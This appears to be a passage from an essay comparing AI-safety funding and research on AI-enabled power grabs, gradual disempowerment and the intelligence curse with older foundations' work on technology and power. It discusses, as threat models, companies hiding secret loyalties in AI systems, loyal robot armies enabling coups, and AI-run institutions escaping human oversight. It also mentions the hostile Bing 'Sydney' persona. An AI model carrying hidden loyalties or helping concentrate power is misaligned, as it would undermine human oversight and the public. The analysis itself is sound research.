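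The argument that the problem is neglected depends on who counts as working on it. A lawyer who defends independent courts is helping to prevent an AI-enabled coup even if she has never thought about AI. Longview partly accepts this, saying that defenses do not have to be specific to AI. The real shortage may be of contact between people who know how power is limited and people who take advanced AI seriously. Paying a political scientist to spend a year on the subject would help, and Longview offers to do so.

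Treating existing inequality as a separate issue is harder to justify. 80,000 Hours explains that as wealth becomes more concentrated, the richest people can more easily gain political influence and prepare a power grab. The people who own the most capital today are also likely to own much of the AI. Longview could reply that its money would make no difference to inequality in general, which is probably true. Research on how AI fortunes turn into political control still seems to fit its call, so the exclusion may rule out less in practice than it appears to.

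A more serious omission is who would make companies and governments accept the proposed rules. 80,000 Hours is hopeful because preventing extreme concentration of power is in the interest of nearly everyone, including most people who hold power. But sharing an interest is not enough to make people organize, as Korpi observed about workers, and some of the people who would have to adopt the rules are the executives and leaders the rules are meant to restrain. Parties, movements and the fear of disorder often forced governments to extend the vote, but the calls ask for very little research on what could apply such pressure now.

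The emphasis on deliberate seizures of power is also a gamble. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar writes that she wishes researchers understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse. People often work on remedies that help with only one of the three. Her preferred example of a remedy for all of them is transparency about who is using which AI and with how much computing power. Longview limits its risk somewhat by funding basic research and considering proposals outside its twelve areas.

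Omissions from a call for proposals matter more when a field has few donors. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* observes that many organizations funded by Coefficient have no other potential main funder. Researchers who want to study how people might lose influence to AI without a coup have far fewer funders to apply to than those who study present-day inequality, which some foundations have cared about for decades.

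## How far does the work draw on political science and sociology?

The best-known texts on AI and political power use a fair amount of political science but little sociology. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the widest range of fields. Davidson and colleagues concentrate on coups and the erosion of democracy, and their argument depends more closely on its sources. Drago and Laine rely on a few sweeping works of history and on research about oil states.

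### What the reference lists contain

AI safety researchers have a reputation for citing mostly each other. A count of references can test this, although it gives a book central to the argument the same weight as one cited in passing.

Each reference in the table below counts once, under the field whose question it addresses, or under its journal's field if the subject is unclear. The author's training makes no difference, so works about the risks of AI count as AI safety even if a philosopher wrote them. Political science includes public administration and international relations, economics includes business research and economic data, and sociology includes media studies and research on how cultures evolve. News, podcasts, government documents, encyclopedia pages, natural science and psychology count as "other."

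| Field | Kulveit and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Political science and history | 15 (21%) | 22 (18%) |
| Sociology, anthropology and science studies | 11 (16%) | 1 (1%) |
| Law and philosophy | 5 (7%) | 7 (6%) |
| Computer science, AI safety and forum posts | 26 (37%) | 66 (55%) |
| Other | 3 (4%) | 17 (14%) |
| **Total** | **70** | **121** |

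For Kulveit and colleagues, the rows for political science and sociology add up to 37 percent, the same as computer science and AI safety. For Davidson and colleagues, they add up to 19 percent. Some of that gap comes from the subject, because the claim that a company could hide a loyalty inside an AI system needs evidence from computer science that this is technically possible.

Several works could be classified differently. Charles Tilly was a sociologist, but his book on how European states formed counts here as history. Three works on whistleblowing are under law and philosophy but could count as management research. The 37 percent would fall to 30 without two works by practitioners (including Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt), two overviews of AI in public administration and a book on the professions. It would rise to 40 if two essays on "cultural drift" by the economist Robin Hanson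 counted as anthropology. Similar classification choices would put the 19 percent between 17 and 21.

Even the 11 works in the sociology row contain little sociology in the ordinary sense. Four are about cultural evolution and three about media. Anthony Giddens's *The Constitution of Society* (1984) is the only work of general social theory. The single entry for Davidson and colleagues is a guide to testing online platforms for discrimination, which could equally count as computer science.

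The two lists share four works, all about AI. None of the 37 works of political science and history appears in both, although both texts start from the idea that rulers need other people's cooperation. While a paper on slow decline and a report on coups will naturally need different books, these researchers seem to share a basic reading list on AI but not one on politics.

Drago and Laine give links and footnotes instead of a reference list, so percentages of their sources would mean little. They cite research on oil states and name the historian Ian Morris, the sociologist Michael Mann, and Robert Higgs, an economic historian who argued that governments keep much of the power they gain in a crisis. They also cite blog posts, and rely on one in a footnote about why some farming societies were less patriarchal than others. They say Walter Scheidel's history of inequality has held up fairly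 well against criticism, "at least per the author."

### Borrowed mechanisms

These writers use political research best when they take an explanation of how something works and ask how AI would change it. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson describes a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book on coups. The plotters call the senior officers to a meeting and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Each officer sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others support it. The tactic depends on what officers believe about each other, so Davidson can say precisely what robots with programmed loyalties would change.

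He also mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He suggests that such a government, with good enough AI, might simply replace the people who would not cooperate.

An explanation as specific as Singh's can also be wrong. Singh assumes that officers badly want to avoid fighting each other, but in Spain in July 1936 many officers were willing to fight, and a half-successful coup became a three-year civil war. An army of robots might behave more like Spain's if different suppliers had given them conflicting rules about whom to obey, and Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers as one safeguard.

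Kulveit and colleagues take their account of culture from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how customs spread and die out. Their example of a pattern suited to machines is "Sydney," the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

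Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. The example is also weaker than it looks, because the pattern spread when people found it funny or alarming enough to write about. A better test would be a style or belief that became common in AI output while people ignored it. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that cultural evolution is not the only approach. Many sociologists would start by asking who owns the media, who pays for the work and whose status it raises.

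The borrowed idea most useful to Drago and Laine is a model by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe. In this model, each form of society that a technology makes possible has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and only the more competitive ones survive. A new technology can therefore leave people worse off by making a harsh but highly competitive society possible, even if it also makes kinder ones possible.

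Their historical example compares bronze with iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell.

AI could resemble either metal. Cheap drones might spread military power as iron did, while data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars might concentrate it. The comparison also overstates how much iron increased ordinary people's political power. The kings of Assyria armed large numbers of foot soldiers with iron but shared very little power with them.

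### Sources that complicate the argument

Other citations support a sentence without affecting the argument, even when the source contains evidence against that argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite fifteen works of political science and history, eight of them in one short account of how states work today. Most of their sources on what AI would change are about technology. They use political science to describe the present but not to test their forecast.

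Tilly's book, for example, is cited for the claim that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for labor, taxes and soldiers. Tilly did argue that rulers who needed these things had to bargain, but he found that the bargain depended on where the resources were. In Russia, where money was scarce, rulers helped landlords bind peasants to the land. In Venice and the Dutch Republic, rulers hired soldiers with merchants' money, and the merchants gained most of the influence.

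That comparison would change the forecast. A state that got its revenue from AI companies might resemble Venice, where only a small group of owners could bargain hard with the state. Because the state would still answer to those owners, this outcome is closer to Davidson's fear of concentrated power than to a world in which all humans lose control.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* to show that officials apply the law with human judgment. Lipsky described teachers, police officers and welfare workers who had too many clients and too little time. They made people wait, relied on stereotypes and favored the cases most likely to turn out well. Replacing such officials could remove prejudice as well as mercy, so whether an applicant gained or lost would depend on how officials had treated her before.

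Giddens is an even odder fit. Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the idea that people shape large social systems, which in turn shape people. But he also insisted that social systems have no needs or purposes of their own, because they exist only through what people do. That comes close to ruling out an economy or state that carries on for its own sake after people have stopped mattering. AI might prove him wrong, but the paper would then need to argue against his theory rather than cite it as support.

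Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of people who flourish while losing influence. They note that many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison is vivid, but it omits that governments deliberately imposed this position by taking Indigenous land through war and broken treaties and putting children in boarding schools to erase their cultures.

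The later history is more encouraging than the metaphor. In 1973 the Nisga'a people of British Columbia lost a land claim in Canada's Supreme Court on a technicality, but most of the judges accepted that Indigenous title could exist in Canadian law. The government began to negotiate, and a treaty giving the Nisga'a land and self-government took effect in 2000. A small group with little economic power won back some of what it had lost, through courts and decades of organizing. Such cases are more useful than the metaphor for a theory in which lost influence never returns.

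Drago and Laine use Mann's term "infrastructural power" for a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. They expect AI to increase this power so much that autocrats could detect nearly every threat. Mann distinguished it from despotic power, which lets rulers act without negotiating with anyone. Modern democracies have a great deal of infrastructural power and little despotic power, so better administration by AI is not enough to produce a despot. The argument also requires a reason why rulers would stop negotiating. The reason given in the essays, that workers would lose their leverage, does not come from Mann.

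### Missing research that would change the claims

Kulveit and colleagues themselves say the problem calls for political science, sociology, anthropology and institutional theory. Some of the missing research would make their fears more precise, and some would suggest different remedies.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run government will become too complex for people to oversee. Legislatures already oversee agencies they barely understand. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two methods of oversight. In "police patrols," legislators inspect an agency's work themselves. With "fire alarms," they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigate when someone does. Members of Congress mostly prefer fire alarms.

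A woman who has wrongly lost her pension knows that something has gone wrong even if no one understands the system that took it away. Research on "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected, would therefore shift attention from making AI decisions understandable to protecting the right to appeal to someone who can reverse them. But this kind of oversight would work badly for harms that people never notice.

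Drago and Laine assume that governments will have the capacity to tax AI companies. Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argued in 2016 that modern states can collect so much tax partly because large firms have many employees. A company that hides wages or profits needs its staff to keep quiet, and any one of them can report it. Suppose each employee who knows about a fraud has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 87 percent with 200 such employees and about 2 percent with two.

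An AI company with hardly any staff would be easier to run dishonestly, at the time when the government most depended on its taxes. Tax authorities might need direct access to the company's records, or AI systems inside the company that report fraud. The essays already suggest AI auditors, mainly to build trust, and this research gives a stronger reason to use them.

Davidson and colleagues argue that anyone, including heads of state and company executives, would want safeguards against coups if they judged from behind a "veil of ignorance." The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Real leaders know their position, so a president with a loyal army may see no reason for safeguards.

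Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), which is in their reference list, offers a better guide. Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In his account, a ruler shares power for as long as his allies can credibly threaten to overthrow him. For each proposed safeguard, they would then need to explain who would notice in time if a leader switched it off and still be strong enough to punish him.

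**Social movements.** If people organize mainly at work, automation could leave them unable to resist. In his 1982 history of the American civil rights movement, Doug McAdam traced much of the movement's strength to Black churches, colleges and local NAACP branches. None of these would disappear with people's jobs, so a researcher could study which organizations outside work are strong enough to lead a movement today. However, churches and colleges still need income, and in the 1950s much of it came from wage earners.

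**Everyday resistance.** Drago and Laine write that a future underclass would probably accept its place, much as most feudal peasants did. They cite no source for the claim about peasants, and the English revolt of 1381 and the German Peasants' War of 1525 are well-known exceptions. The political scientist James Scott spent two years in a Malaysian rice village for *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). He found that poor villagers were polite to rich ones in public but mocked them in private, stole from them and worked slowly.

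The village was also an early case of automation. Combine harvesters had taken away much of the harvest work that poor families lived on. Machines could not yet transplant rice seedlings, and the women who did that work hinted that they would refuse to plant for farmers who hired the combines. The boycott collapsed when the farmers threatened to bring in workers from elsewhere. This supports the fear that partial automation weakens people quickly, and it also shows that people can lose leverage because of other workers as well as machines.

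Davidson and colleagues take up legal interpretation in an appendix, where they consider how a military robot should act when its rules are ambiguous. It could follow the intent of whoever wrote the rules, but that would give the writer hidden power. It could predict how a committee would rule, but then the committee could stage a coup. Or it could follow its own reading of the text, but someone might exploit a loophole. They recommend a huge effort to find and test difficult cases in advance.

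Lawyers have argued over options similar to these three for generations, but none of the seven works under law and philosophy is about interpretation. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that no rule can settle every case in advance, because nobody can foresee every situation. Testing would prevent many failures, but by Hart's argument a country with an automated army would also need people with the authority to decide during a crisis, and a way to stop them from abusing that authority.

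### Who wrote and reviewed the texts

*Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, none of whom listed an affiliation with a department of political science or sociology. Kulveit trained as a physicist, and Krueger and Duvenaud are machine-learning researchers. A later version of the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference, where reviewers can judge claims about AI much better than claims about Tilly's work. Davidson and colleagues published through Forethought, and Drago and Laine published on their own website, so neither text went through an academic journal.

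The authors also read each other's drafts. Duvenaud reviewed *The Intelligence Curse*. Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, two of the seven people Kulveit and colleagues thank, also commented on the coups report. Sam Manning and Lara Thurnherr commented on the coups report and the intelligence curse essays. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that favorable comments from within the group add little independent support.

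Davidson's career shows how directly research on AI and political power grew out of earlier work on AI. He studied physics and philosophy, modeled explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, and worked on how quickly AI might improve before turning to coups. The coups report lists six earlier works that he wrote or co-wrote, all about AI and none about politics. He and Lukas Finnveden did most of the research for the report while Open Philanthropy still employed them. The field's largest funder therefore paid for this research through salaries, which would not appear in a list of grants.

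Like a growth model, the coups report starts from a shortage of people (willing helpers in the report, workers in the model) and examines what happens when AI ends it. This makes the argument clear, but it encourages readers to think of soldiers and officials as a quantity of labor. A political scientist would be more likely to ask what each group wants and which other groups it trusts.

### Political scientists and sociologists who have responded

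Davidson and colleagues consulted specialists. The 38 people they thank by name include Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, political scientists whose books or articles on coups and democratic decline they also cite. This may help explain why the report uses coup research so well, although the authors may simply have read it carefully. The acknowledgments do not show whether the three agreed with the report's conclusions.

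Petr Jedlička has made the most developed sociological reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, though he works at an institute of philosophy. He argues that people would organize against a decline they could see coming.

In March 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published a broader challenge in *Science*. They argued that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They mainly criticized the habit of treating such models as intelligent agents.

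On this view, people have lived for centuries with systems that no individual controls or fully understands, and societies learned to restrain them through elections, regulation and unions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those systems all needed human workers and that AI agents might not. The disagreement is partly about capability, because the comparison with writing or a market fits a chatbot better than it fits the agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

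### Did generalists have to go first?

Generalists often frame a new problem before specialists take it up. A political scientist who knew little about how companies train AI would probably not have thought of secret loyalties, and few specialists would have tried to cover the economy, culture and the state in one paper, as Kulveit and colleagues did. AI also changes faster than academic journals publish, so the systems described in an article that spends two years in review could be several generations old when it appears.

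But slow journals do not explain the gaps, because most of the unused research is old. McCubbins and Schwartz published their article four decades before the coups report, and Scott's study of the rice village is nearly as old, so even researchers in a hurry could have used both. Generalists were also not always the first to write about these subjects. Dafoe, a political scientist, included the politics of AI in a research agenda in 2018, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote that year about AI that replaces workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz for much of their economic argument.

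The model of competition between states that Drago and Laine rely on appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*, a political science journal, in 2024. It was published before all three texts that made these ideas popular with funders, and Kulveit and colleagues also cite it. Specialist research can evidently be published in time to be used when somebody who follows AI also knows the field. A working paper with comments from three or four scholars would take only weeks, and the coups report shows that such scholars are willing to read a draft.

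## How does it differ from the work on technology and power that other foundations fund?

Sociologists and political scientists who study technology can also seek funding outside AI safety. The Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett foundations funded work on technology and power years before AI safety donors issued funding calls on the subject, as did Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. Most of this work concerns the companies and governments that use AI now, and much of it is campaigning, litigation and journalism.

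### From AI ethics to a $500 million coalition

In January 2017, several donors formed a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each gave $10 million, and Hewlett gave $1 million, according to Fortune's *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (2017). The first grants funded work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles.

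Two especially well-known research institutes in this field are Data & Society, which the technology researcher danah boyd started in New York in 2014, and AI Now, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University in 2017. Ford and MacArthur have long been among their supporters. AI Now concentrates on the power of large technology companies, while Data & Society's researchers often use the fieldwork methods of sociology and anthropology.

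Hewlett also funded political economy as a subject in its own right. In December 2020 it committed $50 million over five years to developing a replacement for neoliberalism, which it described as the free-market framework that had dominated economic and political debate for more than forty years. In February 2022, Hewlett and Omidyar Network announced over $40 million for university centers. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Here's What Stands Out About Hewlett's Brainy Bid to Push Past Neoliberalism*, Hewlett gave $35 million for centers at Harvard, Howard, Johns Hopkins and MIT, and Omidyar Network gave $6.5 million to the Santa Fe Institute. Together these grants would cover Forethought's smaller annual budget for about ten years.

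AI was a small part of the plan. The Hewlett Foundation (2022) said the purpose was to rethink the relationships among markets, governments and people. At MIT, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor would study why jobs had become worse for people without college degrees, with technology as one possible cause alongside trade and management. The Santa Fe Institute included "intelligent technologies" in its work on inequality.

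The program drew on several disciplines. The Johns Hopkins center planned to teach political economy through political science, history, sociology and economics. Later in 2022, Hewlett gave $380,000 to a Berkeley network that draws on the same four fields (Hewlett Foundation, *UC Berkeley*, 2022). Longview's 2026 call does not mention sociology.

Humanity AI is the largest of these efforts on AI. Ten foundations launched it in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. They include Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Mellon (which supports the humanities) and Lumina (which supports education). Each foundation makes its own grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, culture, work and security), according to the Associated Press article *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025). A much smaller pooled fund makes joint grants.

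The $500 million is therefore a poor measure of spending on AI and political power. It averages $100 million a year, but some of that will go to protecting artists' work or improving how schools use AI. The founders describe the money as new investment, though outsiders cannot easily tell which grants a foundation would have made anyway.

On May 12, 2026, Humanity AI announced more than $18 million from the pooled fund. It had chosen recipients for $8 million and reserved the rest for a later open call. Ten organizations received $500,000 each, including AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The remaining $3 million of the $8 million was for AI Civics, a program in which Data & Society will bring people together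 in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

The MacArthur Foundation's own grants fund more research. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics, and $1 million for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to study AI's effects on the economy and workers.

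Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), which runs from September 10 to October 21, offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for work on education, labor and culture, but not democracy or security. The people most affected by AI must set each project's goals, and projects that are only research are ineligible. Workers could apply for money to organize around enforceable rules for AI in their workplace, but a political scientist who wanted to model when unions will lose their bargaining power would do better to apply to Longview.

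European foundations pool money through the European AI & Society Fund, which has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. That is a little under €3 million a year, about as much as AI safety donors spend on research into power. The fund's supporters include Hewlett and an Omidyar initiative.

The European AI & Society Fund promises in its *Strategy 2026-2030* to "break the stranglehold of tech corporations" on the direction of AI. It plans to pay advocates across Europe, raise more money for them, and help foundations and campaigners work together. Some of its past grants went to subjects missing from the AI safety calls. For example, the Croatian union Novi Sindikat used one to press for gig workers to count as employees. In November 2024 the fund began supporting 14 researchers, in eight teams, to investigate how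 large American companies dominate the AI market.

This field seems to lack money more than people. In an earlier call, the European AI & Society Fund received 325 applications and could support only 15, according to its *Building Narrative Power*. Research on AI and power has nearly the opposite problem, with people scarcer than money.

### A welfare algorithm seen from both sides

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how differently the two groups approach the same kind of technology. For years, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, and many had to repay sums they could not afford. In 2021, Amnesty International found that racial profiling was part of the algorithm's design, as Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* recounts. The system treated foreign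 nationality as a sign of risk.

Even a fairly accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 families commit fraud, and that the system flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the honest families. It will flag 800 guilty families and 4,950 innocent ones, so about six out of seven flags will be wrong. If foreign nationality raises a family's score, immigrant families will make up an unfair share of those wrongly flagged.

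The older foundations' grantees would say that the tax authority and any company that sold it the technology held power in this case. The harm has already happened. Their evidence would be internal documents, families' accounts and figures on whom the system flagged. They would want the government to stop using the algorithm, compensate the families and let people challenge decisions. Amnesty later made similar demands in Denmark, calling for a halt to the algorithms that look for benefit fraud, according to Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system*.

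Such demands sometimes succeed. Civio, a Spanish transparency group that the European AI & Society Fund supports, spent years in court trying to see the software that decides who gets a discount on electricity. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to give Civio the source code.

Kulveit and colleagues would be more concerned about a future benefits office that no longer needed clerks. Davidson and colleagues would ask whose orders the office's AI obeyed, because a president could use it to cut off his opponents' income. On these views, power would belong to whoever controlled the AI, or eventually to no human. The worst harm they describe has not happened yet, so the evidence has to come from tests of AI systems, historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives. Remedies include AI that refuses illegal orders, and records of its decisions that judges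 and legislators can inspect.

The Dutch case is a problem for some of the AI safety proposals. Officials reviewed high-risk claims by hand, but the system gave them no reason for the score, and their review did not protect the families. Human staff may therefore provide less protection than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The authority also believed the law required parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. An AI trained to follow the law would probably have demanded the same money faster. Such training might prevent a coup, but it would not help people whom the law treats badly.

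The government could fix every problem Amnesty found and still create the danger that worries AI safety researchers. An accurate system that treated all nationalities alike would end the discrimination, but it could also leave the government with a benefits office where nobody could refuse an order.

Members of parliament, journalists and the families' lawyers eventually exposed the scandal, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The case supports the older foundations' preference for paying people who investigate and sue, at least in countries where ministers can still lose their jobs.

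Lenders can hold power too, as well as technology companies and national governments. In Serbia, an automated welfare system relied on faulty data and took social assistance away from poor people, according to Amnesty research cited in Tech Policy Press' *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*. The World Bank had paid for the system, and the Bank's influence came from lending money. This kind of influence gets little attention in the warnings about technology giants or in the coups report.

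The two groups are closer on policing. Statewatch, another grantee of the European AI & Society Fund, has reported that the European Union is creating infrastructure for police and border AI away from public view, according to the fund's *Cultivating our collective strength*. People who fear discrimination at the border want to know what these systems do, and anyone worried about coups should too, because a later government could use the same systems against its opponents.

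### Do warnings about the future help AI companies?

Some people in the older field think that dramatic warnings about AI serve the companies that build it, because a product described as extremely dangerous also sounds extremely powerful to investors. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* observes that Anthropic greatly increased its valuation while warning that its Mythos model could upend the economies and security of entire countries.

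In 2023, DAIR founder Timnit Gebru and three co-authors made a related objection to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They wrote that the institute's letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands.

AI safety researchers can reply that a warning may be both profitable and true. The British government, for example, ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra and did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model could do.

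There is also some evidence against the idea that future risks distract people from immediate harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only public concern, so distraction could still be a problem among donors and legislators, who have limited money and time.

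The charge of distraction is weaker against research on political power than against AI safety in general. Davidson and colleagues treat the heads of AI companies as possible plotters, which does little to promote those companies. But Longview's call leaves out monopoly and antitrust, so a company could adopt every safeguard in it and still own much of the economy. Two of the main AI safety donors were also early investors in Anthropic. The critics have a good case that this research pays too little attention to ordinary corporate power.

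The older foundations also have ties to the industry. Omidyar and Hoffman made their fortunes in technology. Humanity AI's executive director, Beth Goldberg, joined after eight years at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*. One of Humanity AI's first grants went to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and other companies founded.

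On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $50 million for 163 American charities, arts groups and newsrooms (*Supporting Communities*, 2026), six times what Humanity AI's pooled fund awarded in May. Recipients can spend the money as they like and do not have to use OpenAI's products, but a local newsroom that depends on such a grant may still hesitate to investigate the company.

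### Would today's remedies work on more capable AI?

AI safety researchers criticize work on present harms for assuming that AI will stay roughly as it is. Humanity AI wants employers to use AI to "enhance how people work, rather than replace them," according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The announcement acknowledges that workers fear being replaced, but it does not address what would happen if AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Employers would then have little reason to keep their staff, and a union contract would protect workers only until it expired.

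Michele Jawando, the head of Omidyar Network, gave one reply at the launch when she said that AI "is not destiny, it is design." Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued this more fully in *Power and Progress* (2023). They found that new technology had often enriched a small elite, and that ordinary workers shared in the gains mainly when they had enough power to influence how employers used it. If they are right, whether AI replaces people depends partly on who decides how it is used, and foundations can help more people take part in those decisions.

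Drago and Laine would answer that competition leaves the decision-makers little choice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, so they would say there is time to adjust. The older foundations can also point out that families who have lost their benefits need help now, whatever AI can do in ten years.

How fast AI spreads should not greatly change what foundations fund. If it spreads slowly, unions and courts will have time to restrain it, but they will need money. If it spreads quickly, employers will need workers for only a few more years, which makes the case for paying workers to organize now even stronger.

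Campaigners should change the kind of protection they ask for. A rule about how a company monitors its staff is of little use if the company soon has no staff. A share in the ownership of AI, or a right to appeal automated government decisions to a person who can reverse them, could still be useful after most jobs had gone. The AI safety literature can help campaigners choose such demands, but it offers much less help in winning them.

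### Who works across both fields?

The two fields share a few grantees. Ford, MacArthur and the AI ethics fund of 2017 helped pay to launch The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies. The Future of Life Institute later paid The Markup and CalMatters to track AI companies' lobbying. Hewlett has also supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown institute that Open Philanthropy set up.

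Coefficient Giving comes closest to the older foundations' concerns in its call for proposals on AI and poorer countries, which closed on August 21, 2026. The call offered grants of up to $10 million each, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), and unlike Humanity AI's open call, it allowed projects that were only research.

A few scholars also connect the fields. Much of the theory behind labor leverage comes from Acemoglu's older work, and Hewlett supports his current research on jobs. Henry Farrell, whose center at Johns Hopkins also received Hewlett money, co-wrote the *Science* article that compared AI models to markets and bureaucracies. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe. If she is right, concern about long-term risk could also be a reason to work on today's harms.

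Both groups want outsiders to be able to see how governments and companies use AI. Amnesty needs records of automated decisions to prove discrimination, and Longview wants governments to keep such records so that judges and legislators can catch leaders who abuse the systems. Donors from both fields could fund the same lawsuit to obtain those records, even if they disagree about how soon AI will replace people.
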